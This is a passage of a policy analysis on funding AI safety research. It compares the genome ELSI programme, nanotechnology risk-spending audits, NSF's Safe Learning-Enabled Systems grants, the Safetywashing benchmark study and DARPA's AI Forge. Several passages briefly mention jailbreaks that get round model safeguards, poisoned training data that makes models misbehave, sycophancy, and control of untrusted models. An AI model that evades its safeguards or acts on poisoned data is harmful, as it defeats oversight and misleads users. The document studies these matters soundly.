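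Some bioethicists had feared something similar from the start, that ELSI money would draw scholars away from other problems in medicine and make those who took it less willing to criticise the project that paid them. Greenbaum (2013), in *Grand challenge*, reports the opposite complaint, that a "standing army of academic ethicists" who don't know the industry would look for battles to fight. Both complaints are about incentives, and neither comes with a count of the researchers who behaved that way.

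The reserved share therefore protected the budget but not the people who spent it. If NSF reserved money for AI safety and the same officials chose both the capability and safety projects, the safety money would be secure, but the officials might avoid funding work on questions that embarrassed the rest of the programme. A funder could reduce this problem by giving a separate panel the final say over the reserved money.

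### Nanotechnology: a duty without a number

Boyer and McEwen, in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, describe the genome project's ELSI programme as the only one that Congress has required specifically to study the ethical and legal implications of a particular scientific project. Congress later chose a looser rule for nanotechnology.

Nanotechnology means controlling matter at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. Familiar materials can behave differently at this size. Copper, for example, becomes transparent. Very small particles can also get inside cells and may pass from the blood into the brain, so a substance that is safe in ordinary form may not be safe as a nanoparticle.

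President Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in December 2003. According to Science News, it authorised $3.7 billion over four years and called for a national centre to investigate the field's societal, ethical and environmental implications. NIH's legislative summary, *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, also lists a research programme to identify such concerns. The act set no minimum share of funding for this work.

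The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinated the federal effort, but it had no research budget and no power over the budgets of its 25 member agencies. In fiscal year 2006, 13 of those agencies spent about $1.3 billion of their own funds on nanotechnology, and each decided how much would go to studying risks. *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, reports that the federal institute for workplace safety spent all its nanotechnology money on studying risks and the Environmental Protection Agency spent 82%, while the National Science Foundation (NSF) spent 6% and the federal measurement institute, NIST, spent 3%. NSF's nanotechnology budget was so much larger than the safety agencies' that its 6% still made up more than half of all reported federal spending on nanotechnology risks.

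The Initiative reported that safety research received $37.7 million in 2006, about 3% of the total. GAO expected it to receive roughly $59 million in 2008, or 4%. In a 2012 follow-up audit, GAO put the reported figure for 2010 at $90 million, about 5%. Nanotechnology therefore reached about the same percentage that the genome programme had by law, though it had no fixed share. Both reported figures depend on what the agencies classified as safety research, and outsiders had already begun to check those classifications.

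### The recount

The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, in Washington, and the Pew Charitable Trusts set up a research group called the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies in 2005. According to *Nano World* (2006), the Initiative estimated in 2006 that agencies were spending nearly $40 million a year on research into the risks of nanotechnology, but the project's chief science adviser, Andrew Maynard, thought that as little as $11 million of it was highly relevant.

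The project published a fuller recount two years later. In February 2008 the Initiative had released a strategy for risk research that listed 246 projects and said that $68 million had gone to such work in 2006, without giving a figure for each project. The project's researchers read the published abstracts of all 246 and sorted them into four grades. Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, his testimony to a House committee, sets out the method:

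- Research was *highly* relevant if most of it specifically and explicitly concerned the health, environmental or safety implications of nanotechnology. A $300,000 study of how carbon nanotubes damage the lungs qualified.
- It was *substantially* relevant if it aimed at an application or at basic knowledge but would clearly inform the study of risks. A project on delivering drugs to tumours with nanoparticles received this grade.
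- It had *some* relevance if it might produce useful safety data along the way, as with a project on a possible Alzheimer's treatment.
- It was *marginally* relevant if the connection was slight. The list included the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, which received over $28 million a year.

Only 62 of the 246 projects were highly relevant. They received about $13 million in 2006, around 1% of federal spending on nanotechnology and a fifth of the $68 million. Maynard told the committee that the Initiative had been right to list all the projects, since each had some relevance, but that the $68 million figure was "highly misleading" without relevance grades or project budgets.

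GAO checked the official total of $37.7 million at about the same time and found a much smaller discrepancy. The total was supposed to include only research mainly about risks. GAO staff reviewed abstracts and grant applications for the 119 projects that five agencies had reported, and asked officials about the doubtful ones. They concluded that 22 projects, worth $6.5 million, were mainly about something else.

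The table compares the figures for 2006.

| Who counted | What they counted | Money |
|---|---|---|
| The Initiative's 2008 strategy | All research it listed as relevant to risks | $68 million |
| The Initiative's official total | Research mainly about risks | $37.7 million |
| GAO | Research mainly about risks at five agencies, after checking | $30.5 million |
| Maynard | Highly or substantially relevant projects from the strategy | $28.9 million |
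| Maynard | Highly relevant projects from the strategy | $12.8 million |
| Maynard | Highly relevant projects, including some that the strategy missed | $20.4 million |

The size of the exaggeration depends a good deal on how relevant research must be to count. If "substantially" relevant work counts, Maynard's total is close to GAO's. His comparison with the $68 million is also a little unfair to the Initiative, because the strategy covered more kinds of research than the official total did. It included many NIH projects on drug delivery, which GAO says the agencies left out of the official total because the projects' main purpose was not to study risks.

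The recount also has weaknesses. It relies on judging abstracts, which are short and sometimes flattering descriptions of the work. One of the largest items the project's researchers rated highly relevant was a $948,159 programme on asthma near the Mexican border. The published list also omits the amounts for more than a dozen of the projects rated highly relevant, and the amounts it includes add up to only about $11 million, so readers can't fully check the $12.8 million figure.

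The comparison with Europe is less reliable. *Europe spends nearly twice as much as US on nanotech risk research* (2008), a press release about the recount, bases its headline on about $24 million in Europe and $13 million in the United States. But Maynard's wider inventory gave $20.4 million for the United States, which would reduce Europe's lead to about 16%. The European figure may have missed projects too.

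Still, both counts show that the agencies had reported more safety research than they were doing. Nobody could have known this from the published totals.

### Why the agencies mislabelled projects

GAO traced the classification of some projects as risk research to a change in the Initiative's categories. Until 2004 the Initiative had a category for using nanotechnology to improve the environment. The following year it adopted new categories, dropping that one and adding one for environmental, health and safety risks. Programme managers told GAO that they had put projects already under way in the risk category because it was the closest match.

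As a result, the safety total included attempts to use nanotechnology to filter water, clean polluted soil and detect toxic gases. These projects may have been worthwhile, but they would not show whether nanoparticles were dangerous. The agencies had funded much of this work before the safety category existed, so they were relabelling it, though not necessarily to deceive anyone.

NSF reported 66 projects as risk research, with $21.1 million in funding. GAO rejected 20 of them, which had received $6.4 million. It also rejected two projects from the workplace safety institute, but none from the Environmental Protection Agency, NIH or NIST. An agency that supports every kind of science probably has more borderline projects than one with a narrow mission, and more freedom in how it describes them.

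The totals also omitted some relevant work. The Food and Drug Administration had run 15 projects on possible health risks, including one on whether nanoparticles in sunscreen pass through the skin, but they weren't counted because the agency had no research budget to report from. Safety data from NIH's work on drug delivery was left out too. GAO didn't estimate whether these omissions outweighed the $6.5 million, so the true figure for work that produced useful safety knowledge could be higher than its corrected total.

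In 2008 GAO recommended clearer guidance on reporting, and the White House science office largely agreed. In 2012 GAO still found that 18% of the 2010 projects it reviewed were not clearly about risks, almost the same proportion as in 2006. It again blamed the lack of detailed guidance. The reported budget had more than doubled in the meantime, so the error involved more money.

### The call for a fixed 10%

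Maynard wanted Congress to require that at least 10% of federal nanotechnology research money go to environmental, health and safety research. At least $50 million a year would go to answering urgent questions from regulators and industry, and the rest to more exploratory work. He had a worked-out research plan for the $50 million, based on an assessment of the most pressing research needs in 2006. The 10% was a round number with no such calculation behind it, like the one-third proposal for AI. On the 2008 budget of about $1.4 billion, it would have come to $140 million, more than twice what the agencies expected to report spending on this research.

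He also asked for a coordinator with some authority over the money, a strategy with measurable goals, and a public database of projects and their budgets. These requests matter as much as the percentage. Without a public list, agencies could have met much of the 10% minimum by extending the label to more projects, and the minimum would have given them more reason to do so. More money would not have fixed the strategy itself, either. In December 2008 a National Research Council committee found serious shortfalls in it, according to *Panel blasts federal nanotech risk research strategy* (2008).

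No fixed share became law, because Congress never renewed the 2003 act. The House passed the *National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, but the Senate did not. In his testimony, Maynard had praised the draft of that bill for making a coordinator responsible for a 10% minimum. In 2010 the House science committee added new amendments to a larger science bill, but Congress removed them before enacting it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013). Nobody introduced a comprehensive renewal in the next Congress. A later edition of that report describes another attempt in 2015, which was then still in a House subcommittee.

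The way agencies were funded was another obstacle because, as Maynard acknowledged, there was no single nanotechnology budget to divide. A 10% rule would have had to specify whether every agency must spend 10%, which would have greatly affected NIST but not the workplace safety institute, or whether someone could move money between agencies to reach 10% overall. GAO noted that environmental and industry groups wanted more central direction, but thought this might be difficult given how the government funds research. The genome law avoided this problem because it applied to one institute with one budget.

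### How far the cases apply to AI

For 30 years, a legal minimum kept money available to study the risks of genome research, even during long stretches when probably few people outside the field were paying attention. Spending on nanotechnology safety also rose, but during years of hearings, audits and hostile press releases. If those pressures had faded, the agencies could have cut the budget or counted other work as safety research without breaking the law. This is a fairly good argument for giving safety research a fixed share of funding if the money is meant to last.

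But ELSI research looks very different from gene sequencing, and lawyers and ethicists do much of it, so a geneticist would struggle to pass off a sequencing project as ELSI research. AI safety researchers use the same models and methods as capability researchers, and are often the same people. In this respect AI is closer to nanotechnology, where safety researchers and developers studied the same particles.

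AI projects may be even harder to label correctly. A study that exposes lung cells to nanotubes is clearly about toxicity, but training a model on human feedback can make it both safer and more useful. A funder could also repeat the nanotechnology mistake by counting projects that use AI to detect fraud or cyberattacks as research on the risks of AI. NSF mislabelled about 30% of the money it reported as nanotechnology safety funding. If it reserved a third of its 2027 AI request for safety research and mislabelled the same share, about $66 million a year would go to other work. This figure is only an illustration, since NSF could write a better definition this time, but an error that large is worth planning for.

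The genome programme's weak record on policy is less worrying for AI safety. A nationwide ban on genetic discrimination needed an act of Congress, whereas a company can adopt a better way of testing its models as soon as someone publishes it. But NIH could change how geneticists worked because it paid many of them. NSF has no such leverage over the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, so it can't make them use what its researchers discover.

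The percentages in both cases are also much smaller than a third, so neither provides much evidence about what happens when a funder reserves that much. Five per cent of NSF's 2027 AI request would be about $33 million a year, and Maynard's 10% would be about $66 million. At 5%, most geneticists could carry on as before, which may be one reason the share survived.

The problem that stopped Maynard's 10% proposal would be smaller for AI if the rule applied only to NSF, which controls its own budget. It would return if Congress tried to cover every agency that funds AI research. In either case, the funder would need to publish a list of the projects it counted, with each project's budget and the reason it qualified, so that outsiders could repeat the count. The funder could also exclude projects that mainly make systems more capable, as NSF tried to do when it set up its own AI safety programme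 in 2023.

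## The National Science Foundation's safety programme of 2023 and 2024

NSF ran its programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is any system that uses machine learning, such as a driverless car or software that recommends medical treatments. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, and the yearly $10 million is about 1% of what it planned to spend on AI in 2025. NSF also had to write rules defining which projects counted as safety research.

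### What applicants had to show

NSF published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), on 27 February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. US universities and non-profit research organisations could apply by deadlines in May 2023 or January 2024. A "Foundation" project could receive up to $800,000 over at most three years, and a "Synergy" project up to $1.5 million over at most four. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year and planned at most five Foundation and four Synergy awards per deadline, which would total $10 million if every project received the maximum.

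Applicants had 15 pages to describe their project, and the description had to include four sections with fixed headings:

- *Components* covered the parts of the system that learn, and why they suited the system.
- *Rationale* explained in plain language what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, and why that mattered.
- *Safety Plan* stated the conditions under which the system would be safe, and gave a technique for establishing how safe it was.
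- *Validation* explained how the team would check that the technique worked, using simulations, prototypes and actual systems.

NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one of these sections and any Synergy proposal that didn't plan experiments on an actual system. Reviewers judged the rest on the four sections as well as NSF's usual criteria of intellectual merit and broader impacts, so NSF could reject an otherwise strong proposal for a weak safety plan.

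Suppose a team wanted to build a drone that learns to fly inside buildings. Its components would be the camera software and the part that steers. In the rationale, the team might state that the drone must never hit a person or the ceiling. In the safety plan, the team might assume that the lights are on and that nobody moves faster than a running pace. It might also propose a monitor that calculates how close the drone is to breaking the rule, and it would fly the drone for validation.

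The same form is much harder to fill in for a chatbot. The team could promise that the chatbot will never give harmful medical advice, but would then have to define harmful advice precisely and state its assumptions about what users will type. NSF did allow such projects, as its call covered general-purpose systems that other people later adapt and listed methods for interpreting a model's internal logic as one route to safety. NSF accepted experimental evidence as well as mathematical proof, because checking a system on every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible".

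### What NSF excluded

The call ruled out four kinds of proposal, two of which were more contentious than the others. The two less contentious exclusions kept proposals focused on safety. NSF would not fund work on learning systems that ignored the systems' safety, or work that used existing methods without attention to problems such as rare, extreme events.

NSF excluded proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better results on standard measures, such as accuracy. The professor from the first section, whose image software learns from fewer labelled pictures, could make a driverless car safer if her software also recognised pedestrians more reliably. But NSF would have turned her down, because the gain would come from accuracy. She would have had a better chance with software that detects when a picture is unlike any it has learned from, so that the car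 can slow down. The University of Wisconsin–Madison won a first-round grant for detecting such unfamiliar data.

The call doesn't explain this exclusion, but the public-good argument would support it, because companies can sell accuracy.

The word "primarily" is hard to apply because most proposals would improve several things at once, and applicants didn't have to separate the effects in any of the four required sections. A team had to show that its system would be safe, but not that a better ordinary model would be less safe. Unless a reviewer thought to ask, a project could meet every formal requirement and still get most of its safety from better performance.

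The last exclusion was research on securing systems against adversaries. The programme could fund work on a car that misreads a stop sign because snow covers it, but not on one that misreads it because a vandal has put tape on it, even though the weakness in the software may be the same. One of the first grants went to a University of Virginia project with "adversarial scenarios" in its title. It presumably qualified because its scenarios are rare but realistic traffic situations in which nobody attacks the car.

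NSF may have wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. Michael Littman, who directed its division for intelligent systems, told Federal News Network that NSF had many other programmes for particular problems in AI and computer security. But the exclusion removed some of the research that a study of safety benchmarks suggests is easiest to tell apart from capability work.

### Testing whether safety is separate from capability

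A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare AI models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether more capable models automatically score higher on the benchmarks used to measure safety. If they do, a developer can raise a "safety" score just by training a bigger model. The title refers to presenting that higher score as progress in safety.

Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, including maths problems and medical questions. They rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most:

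capability score = *w*₁ × (result on test 1) + … + *w*₁₂ × (result on test 12)

The method chooses the weights, *w*. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results, so it is a reasonable summary of how capable each model was.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their result on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

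| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
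| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. The MT-Bench result is unsurprising, since people tend to prefer more capable assistants. On the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, more capable models did worse. Companies won't solve the problems those benchmarks measure just by making their models more capable, so the case for funding work on them is stronger.

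Jailbreaks belong to this group, with correlations between −28% and −43% on all three of the study's jailbreak benchmarks. Yet NSF had excluded research on adversaries, which includes defending a model against people who write jailbreak prompts. Some older tests of resistance to attack gave the opposite result. ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5%. A funder therefore can't sort projects by topic alone.

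Even the choice of measure can put the same property on either side of the line. NSF's call named unjustified confidence as one of the failures it wanted researchers to prevent. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts, and a lower total is better:

Brier score = average of (confidence − *p*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

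Here *p* is the share of answers the model gets right at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. The first part is therefore zero for both. But the second part is 0.21 for the 70% model and about 0.05 for the 95% model, which gets a better score only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score. When they used only the calibration part, the correlation fell to 20.1%. A reviewer who didn't know this could easily approve a capability project as a calibration project.

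Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one of three sources of safetywashing, because researchers may describe their work as safety research to appeal to funders. They studied benchmarks, not proposals, so their study doesn't show how often this happens. Similar mislabelling had occurred in nanotechnology, where agencies counted work on water filters as research on the technology's risks.

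Their method also has limits as a test for grants. A high correlation across many models doesn't make every project that uses the benchmark a capability project. A team can test one model with and without its safety technique, which largely holds capability constant. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they think the practice tends to break down once a benchmark becomes popular and developers compete on it. They left out anomaly detection and transparency because those fields had no well-established benchmarks, so their figures couldn't have shown whether Wisconsin's project on unfamiliar data qualified. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so a funder would need to repeat the calculation with current ones.

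Still, the study suggests a simple improvement to NSF's rules, which could have required the validation section to include a comparison with a larger or more accurate model that doesn't use the proposed technique. If that model did just as well, reviewers would have a concrete reason to reject the project. This comparison is fairly easy for chatbots, because researchers can test dozens of existing models, but probably much harder for a robot built in one laboratory.

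### What the money paid for

In the first round, NSF funded 11 projects for $10.9 million, slightly more than it had planned. The table groups them by subject, based on NSF's short summaries.

| Subject | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 5 | A Princeton monitor that watches driverless cars and home robots and intervenes when necessary |
| Generative AI | 2 | Harvard's checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT |
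| Electric power | 1 | Stress tests by Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, for rare events |
| Learning methods without a single application | 3 | Wisconsin's detection of unfamiliar data |

The table divides the projects only roughly. Harvard's summary is the only one that mentions generative AI. The second project in that row, from UCLA and the University of Illinois, is there because its title refers to systems that generate output in sequence. The count for robots may be slightly low, because Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, reports that two grants went to members of the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, and the table counts one of them as a general method.

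Part of the explanation is that the required sections suited robots. An engineer can state exactly where a drone may fly, and then try to prove that it will stay there. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most grantees had backgrounds in fields that do this kind of work: control theory, which studies how to keep machines such as aircraft within set limits; systems that combine software with physical equipment; or formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software does what it should. These methods work best on small systems. Researchers have used them to check a family of neural networks that help drones avoid mid-air collisions, but strong guarantees are hard to obtain in practice for large language models.

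The timing may have mattered too, because researchers had only three months between the call and the first deadline, and few of them had worked on chatbots for long. Littman's description of the programme's aim also fits physical engineering. He compared it to the safety of bridges and aeroplanes, and said the challenge was to build software that stays safe as it keeps adapting to new data.

The concentration on robots weakens one argument for spending public money. The workshop participants thought industry gave safety a lower priority because companies find it hard to make money from it. That seems less true of driverless cars than of most other AI, since a manufacturer whose cars crash can lose its customers and its permission to operate. But NSF did ask for general theories that would apply beyond one machine, and a good method for monitoring a robot might also help with software agents,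 though most of the results that would show this don't exist yet.

The second round seems to have followed the same pattern. It included at least three projects on autonomous machines. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who combine software with physical systems, has entries for two of them. *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* covers a Purdue University project on driverless cars and delivery drones in near-collisions. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* sets out a Georgia Tech plan to combine learning that uses an explicit model of how the machine's surroundings behave with learning directly from experience. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* records the third award, for robots that help older people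 live at home. The award is $1,499,417, which is $583 below the limit for a Synergy project. Three projects are too few to describe the whole round, but none of them suggests a shift towards chatbots.

It is too early to judge the programme by its results. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* gives 30 November 2026 as the end date of one first-round grant, which pays $270,913 for tests on small autonomous vehicles. The grant's final report is due 120 days later, in late March 2027. The Purdue and Georgia Tech grants run until September 2027.

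NSF also chose a standard of success that will be hard to apply. The agency would consider the programme successful if future developers could explain informally why their systems were safe to use in unpredictable environments and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. NSF was right not to judge the programme only by the number of papers. But it set no date for meeting the standard, and developers might learn to do this for reasons unrelated to the grants.

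### The philanthropic partners

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. Good Ventures is the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. If the programme's $20 million budget included the grant, private money covered a quarter of it.

Private donors could abuse such an arrangement by steering grants to their friends or people who share their views. NSF's rules addressed this by barring employees of the two organisations from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. They could observe the review process, but NSF ran it and made the decisions. The awards suggest that the separation worked. Open Philanthropy classed its gift as work on potential risks from advanced AI, and a donor picking projects for that purpose would probably have chosen more than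 two on generative AI.

The rules did less to limit two other kinds of influence. The partners could read the proposals, the panel summaries and the anonymized reviews, and NSF shared information from the grantees' annual and final reports with them. This could help good projects, because a philanthropist can fund one that NSF couldn't afford. But Open Philanthropy was the largest private funder of AI safety, and many applicants might want its money later, so some may have avoided proposing work that questioned its priorities. NSF could have reduced this risk by sharing only the proposals it funded.

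The donors may also have influenced the choice of subject. A $5 million gift is attractive to an agency with a limited budget, and this one was combined with as much as $15 million in public money. If NSF would not have started the programme without the gift, a private organisation helped decide how an agency spent taxpayers' money, though NSF was free to refuse. Otherwise, the gift paid for more safety research. If safety were a standard part of public funding, the programme would not need a donor to get started.

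### The workshop and the end of the programme

In February 2025, Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania brought the grantees together with researchers on machine-learning theory and language models. One working group tried to define safety and found no single definition that covered what people meant by it. Its members distinguished three kinds:

- A system can be safe in what it does, as when a car never exceeds the speed limit.
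- It can be safe against adversaries.
- It can be safe for the people who use it, which depends partly on whether it can explain its behaviour and its limits.

On the third view, a model that gives a correct answer for the wrong reasons is unsafe. This test is useful to a funder because a model could not pass it through higher accuracy alone. The participants also agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, but the same spill in the home of someone who needs assistance could cause serious harm. One set of accuracy or safety scores is therefore unlikely to work for every grant, so a funder would still need reviewers who know the particular use.

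Another working group discussed attacks and defences, including jailbreaks and poisoned training data, which someone has altered so that a model trained on it later misbehaves. Two years after NSF excluded adversaries, a workshop built around its grantees made them one of its four main topics. The participants stood to benefit from more safety funding, but this part of their agenda fits the benchmark results well. It would be sensible for a new programme to drop the exclusion, or at least to ensure that a security programme covers the same problems in AI.

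NSF has not issued another call, and its programme page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, now lists the opportunity as archived. The original call had only two deadlines, so the programme ended without NSF having to cancel it. A team with a similar idea can still apply to Future CoRe, but there it competes with the professor's image software and has no safety criterion in its favour. The workshop participants argued that a research programme focused on AI safety would bring their separate fields together. NSF later returned to the subject in a programme with DARPA, the US military's research agency.

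## The US turn to national security: AI Forge and the bills in Congress

NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026, following a White House recommendation. The programme offers universities money for one-year projects on understanding AI systems, controlling them and defending them against attack. It is a dedicated programme, as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was, but its purpose is national security.

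### From the AI Action Plan to 15 challenges

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of it is about building and using AI faster, but one part concerns interpretability, control and robustness. In a passage that Breaking Defense quotes, the plan says engineers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". That makes advanced AI hard to use in defence, or anywhere else that lives are at stake.

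The administration wanted DARPA to lead new research on the problem, working with NSF and the Commerce Department, according to *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, a summary by the advocacy group ARI. It also wanted these subjects in the next national strategy for AI research. The plan states what the president wants from agencies but gives them no money, and a later president can drop it.

Joe O'Brien, the lead author of the survey that rated 105 research topics, welcomed the research provisions in a comment for IAPS, the think tank where he works. He also wanted the new research to cover subjects that companies neglect, such as interactions between AI systems, on which Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers.

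AI Forge's agenda came out of a workshop with eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from the military, the intelligence agencies and elsewhere in government, according to DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice that asked universities to describe what they could do. The agenda lists 15 research challenges in three areas. Interpretability here means letting a system's operators understand its behaviour and decisions. Control means producing evidence that a model stays within set limits, and preparing to keep human control over more capable models. Adversarial robustness means building systems that still work under deliberate attack, a subject that Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had excluded.

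NSF says the partners will revisit the challenges every six months, and they have already made large changes. The second-round agenda, on the programme's home page (GovSignals, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*), has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth area, assurance. This area covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change and how to check scientific results that no human expert could have produced. Another challenge concerns control over AI systems that do research on their own. None of the nine has interactions between AI systems in its title.

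AI Forge revises its list of challenges often, which suits a subject that changes this quickly, whereas Safe Learning-Enabled Systems kept the same exclusions through both of its deadlines. But a professor who spends the summer preparing a proposal for AI Forge may find in the autumn that her challenge is no longer on the list. Unsuccessful teams can apply again only if their idea fits the new list.

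### How universities get the money

A university first joins the forum, a group of universities, companies and government agencies that is supposed to fund and guide the projects. Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competitions. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the steps:

1. Riverside Research sends the call to the forum's members, and each interested university replies with a five-page abstract.
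2. A governing council chooses some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day".
3. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
4. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

Each university may submit only one abstract per round, on one challenge. A large computer science department could easily have five groups with good ideas. All five could have applied under Future CoRe, but here the university has to choose one before the council sees any abstracts.

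DARPA's notice gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, but the first-round limit was $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads. The table compares that limit with the two NSF competitions.

| Grant | Total | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical Future CoRe award | $450,000 to $1 million | 3–4 years | $150,000–250,000 |
| Largest Safe Learning-Enabled Systems award | $1.5 million | 4 years | $375,000 |
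| Largest AI Forge award, first round | $1.5 million | 1 year | $1.5 million |

AI Forge's projects are therefore much more intensive. Cloud computing comes on top of the $1.5 million, and the forum is meant to give universities access to the companies' models and computing power. If this works, it would remove one of the main obstacles to academic safety research. The short projects also address the complaint that a four-year grant is too slow for AI. But a doctoral student needs funding for several years, so a university can't safely hire one on a 12-month contract.

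DARPA gives no total budget in its notice but expects "several" awards a year. If that means five at the first-round limit, AI Forge would spend $7.5 million a year, less than Safe Learning-Enabled Systems did. Five awards of $3 million would cost $15 million, or about 7% of what reserving a third of NSF's 2027 AI request would provide. Both estimates could be far too low if the partners fund more projects.

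In August 2026, after the first round had closed to applicants, GovSignals counted 129 institutions participating in the programme, but no active projects or published outcomes. DARPA had received nearly 130 responses to its notice, and says they confirm an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme. They are weaker evidence than that, because each response was at most eight pages long and committed the university to nothing, but they are some evidence that American universities are interested in this kind of work. If all 129 institutions entered one round and five won, the success rate would be about 4%, lower than the 7% NSF expects for its research proposals in 2027.

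The rules on results are good for the public. Universities have to share what they produce, preferably under an open-source licence, and DARPA told those unwilling to share not to respond. A defence programme could have kept everything secret, but this one asks for fundamental research, which in American policy means work that scientists ordinarily publish.

### Whether companies neglect this research

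The argument for spending public money is close to the public-good argument. DARPA writes in its announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that many of the most important AI problems for national security remain "underexplored because they lack immediate commercial applications".

This is truer in some areas than in others. By 2024, companies had published a good deal on interpretability but nothing on controlling untrusted models. Resistance to attack falls somewhere between the two. Companies have an obvious reason to stop people from bypassing their safeguards, but they can't expect more capable models to solve the problem.

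A better version of the argument is that the military needs more reliable systems than most customers do. A company can sell a chatbot that makes a serious mistake once in a thousand answers, because most customers will forgive it or never notice. An officer who uses the same model to sort reports of incoming missiles can't accept that rate, and has to assume that an enemy is looking for the question that makes it fail. Few customers would pay for the extra reliability, so companies may stop working on a topic long before the military would want. This would justify public money even for interpretability, provided that the projects aim at the military's stricter standard.

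AI Forge is also meant to speed up AI adoption in government and industry, and NSF's Erwin Gianchandani said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities", though that may just be press-release language. NSF's earlier programme rejected projects that would improve safety mainly by improving performance. If AI Forge's council doesn't apply a similar test, some of the money could pay for capability research for a military customer.

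The companies' role could also create conflicts of interest. They helped choose the challenges, and DARPA's notice warned universities that company representatives who join the forum may read their submissions. DARPA tells the companies that taking part will add to their "national security credibility" and let them help shape how the government verifies AI systems. A professor whose project would expose a serious flaw in one company's model might hesitate to describe it to that company in advance, especially if she needs its cooperation to get access. Genome research had a similar conflict when its researchers and critics depended on the same institute for money. But outsiders can't study the newest models unless companies agree, so giving the companies some influence is probably necessary.

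### What a security purpose leaves out

Of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists, only NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, are outside defence and intelligence. The list includes no health, education or consumer agency, so no sponsor is responsible for problems such as a hospital system that misses unusual tumours or a lending model that treats black applicants worse.

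Some of the research would help with those problems anyway. A method that shows why a model identified a tank in a photograph may also show why it missed a tumour. But some civilian problems have no close military equivalent. A chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager's delusions can do great harm without disobeying its operator or coming under attack. Researchers in a programme about control and adversaries would have little reason to study it.

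Foreign researchers face more restrictions than they would at NSF. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Someone on a skilled-worker visa can be its technical lead, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs government approval before Pitch Day. Many graduate students in American computer science are foreign citizens, so this requirement will affect ordinary university groups. Foreign universities can't apply, even though a flaw in a widely used model can affect people in any country.

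AI Forge also excludes national laboratories, and non-profit research groups can't apply on their own. This affects organisations such as Redwood Research, which was developing control methods before the government took up the subject. Such groups could perhaps join a university's team as consultants, if Riverside Research approves.

AI Forge also leaves little room for researchers to choose their own questions. Under Future CoRe, a professor who thinks everyone is asking the wrong question can propose a better one, and her reviewers may agree. In AI Forge, she has to start from a question that officials and companies have already written. That is reasonable for one programme, but it would be a poor way to run all of a country's safety research, because researchers have often discovered AI's failures before anyone in government or industry thought to ask about them.

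A serious counterargument is that armed forces will use AI whether or not universities help, and a malfunction in a military system could kill people. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the programme as a way to get alignment research into government and military systems. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. However, officers who trust a system more may also give it more to do, so better safety research could lead to riskier uses.

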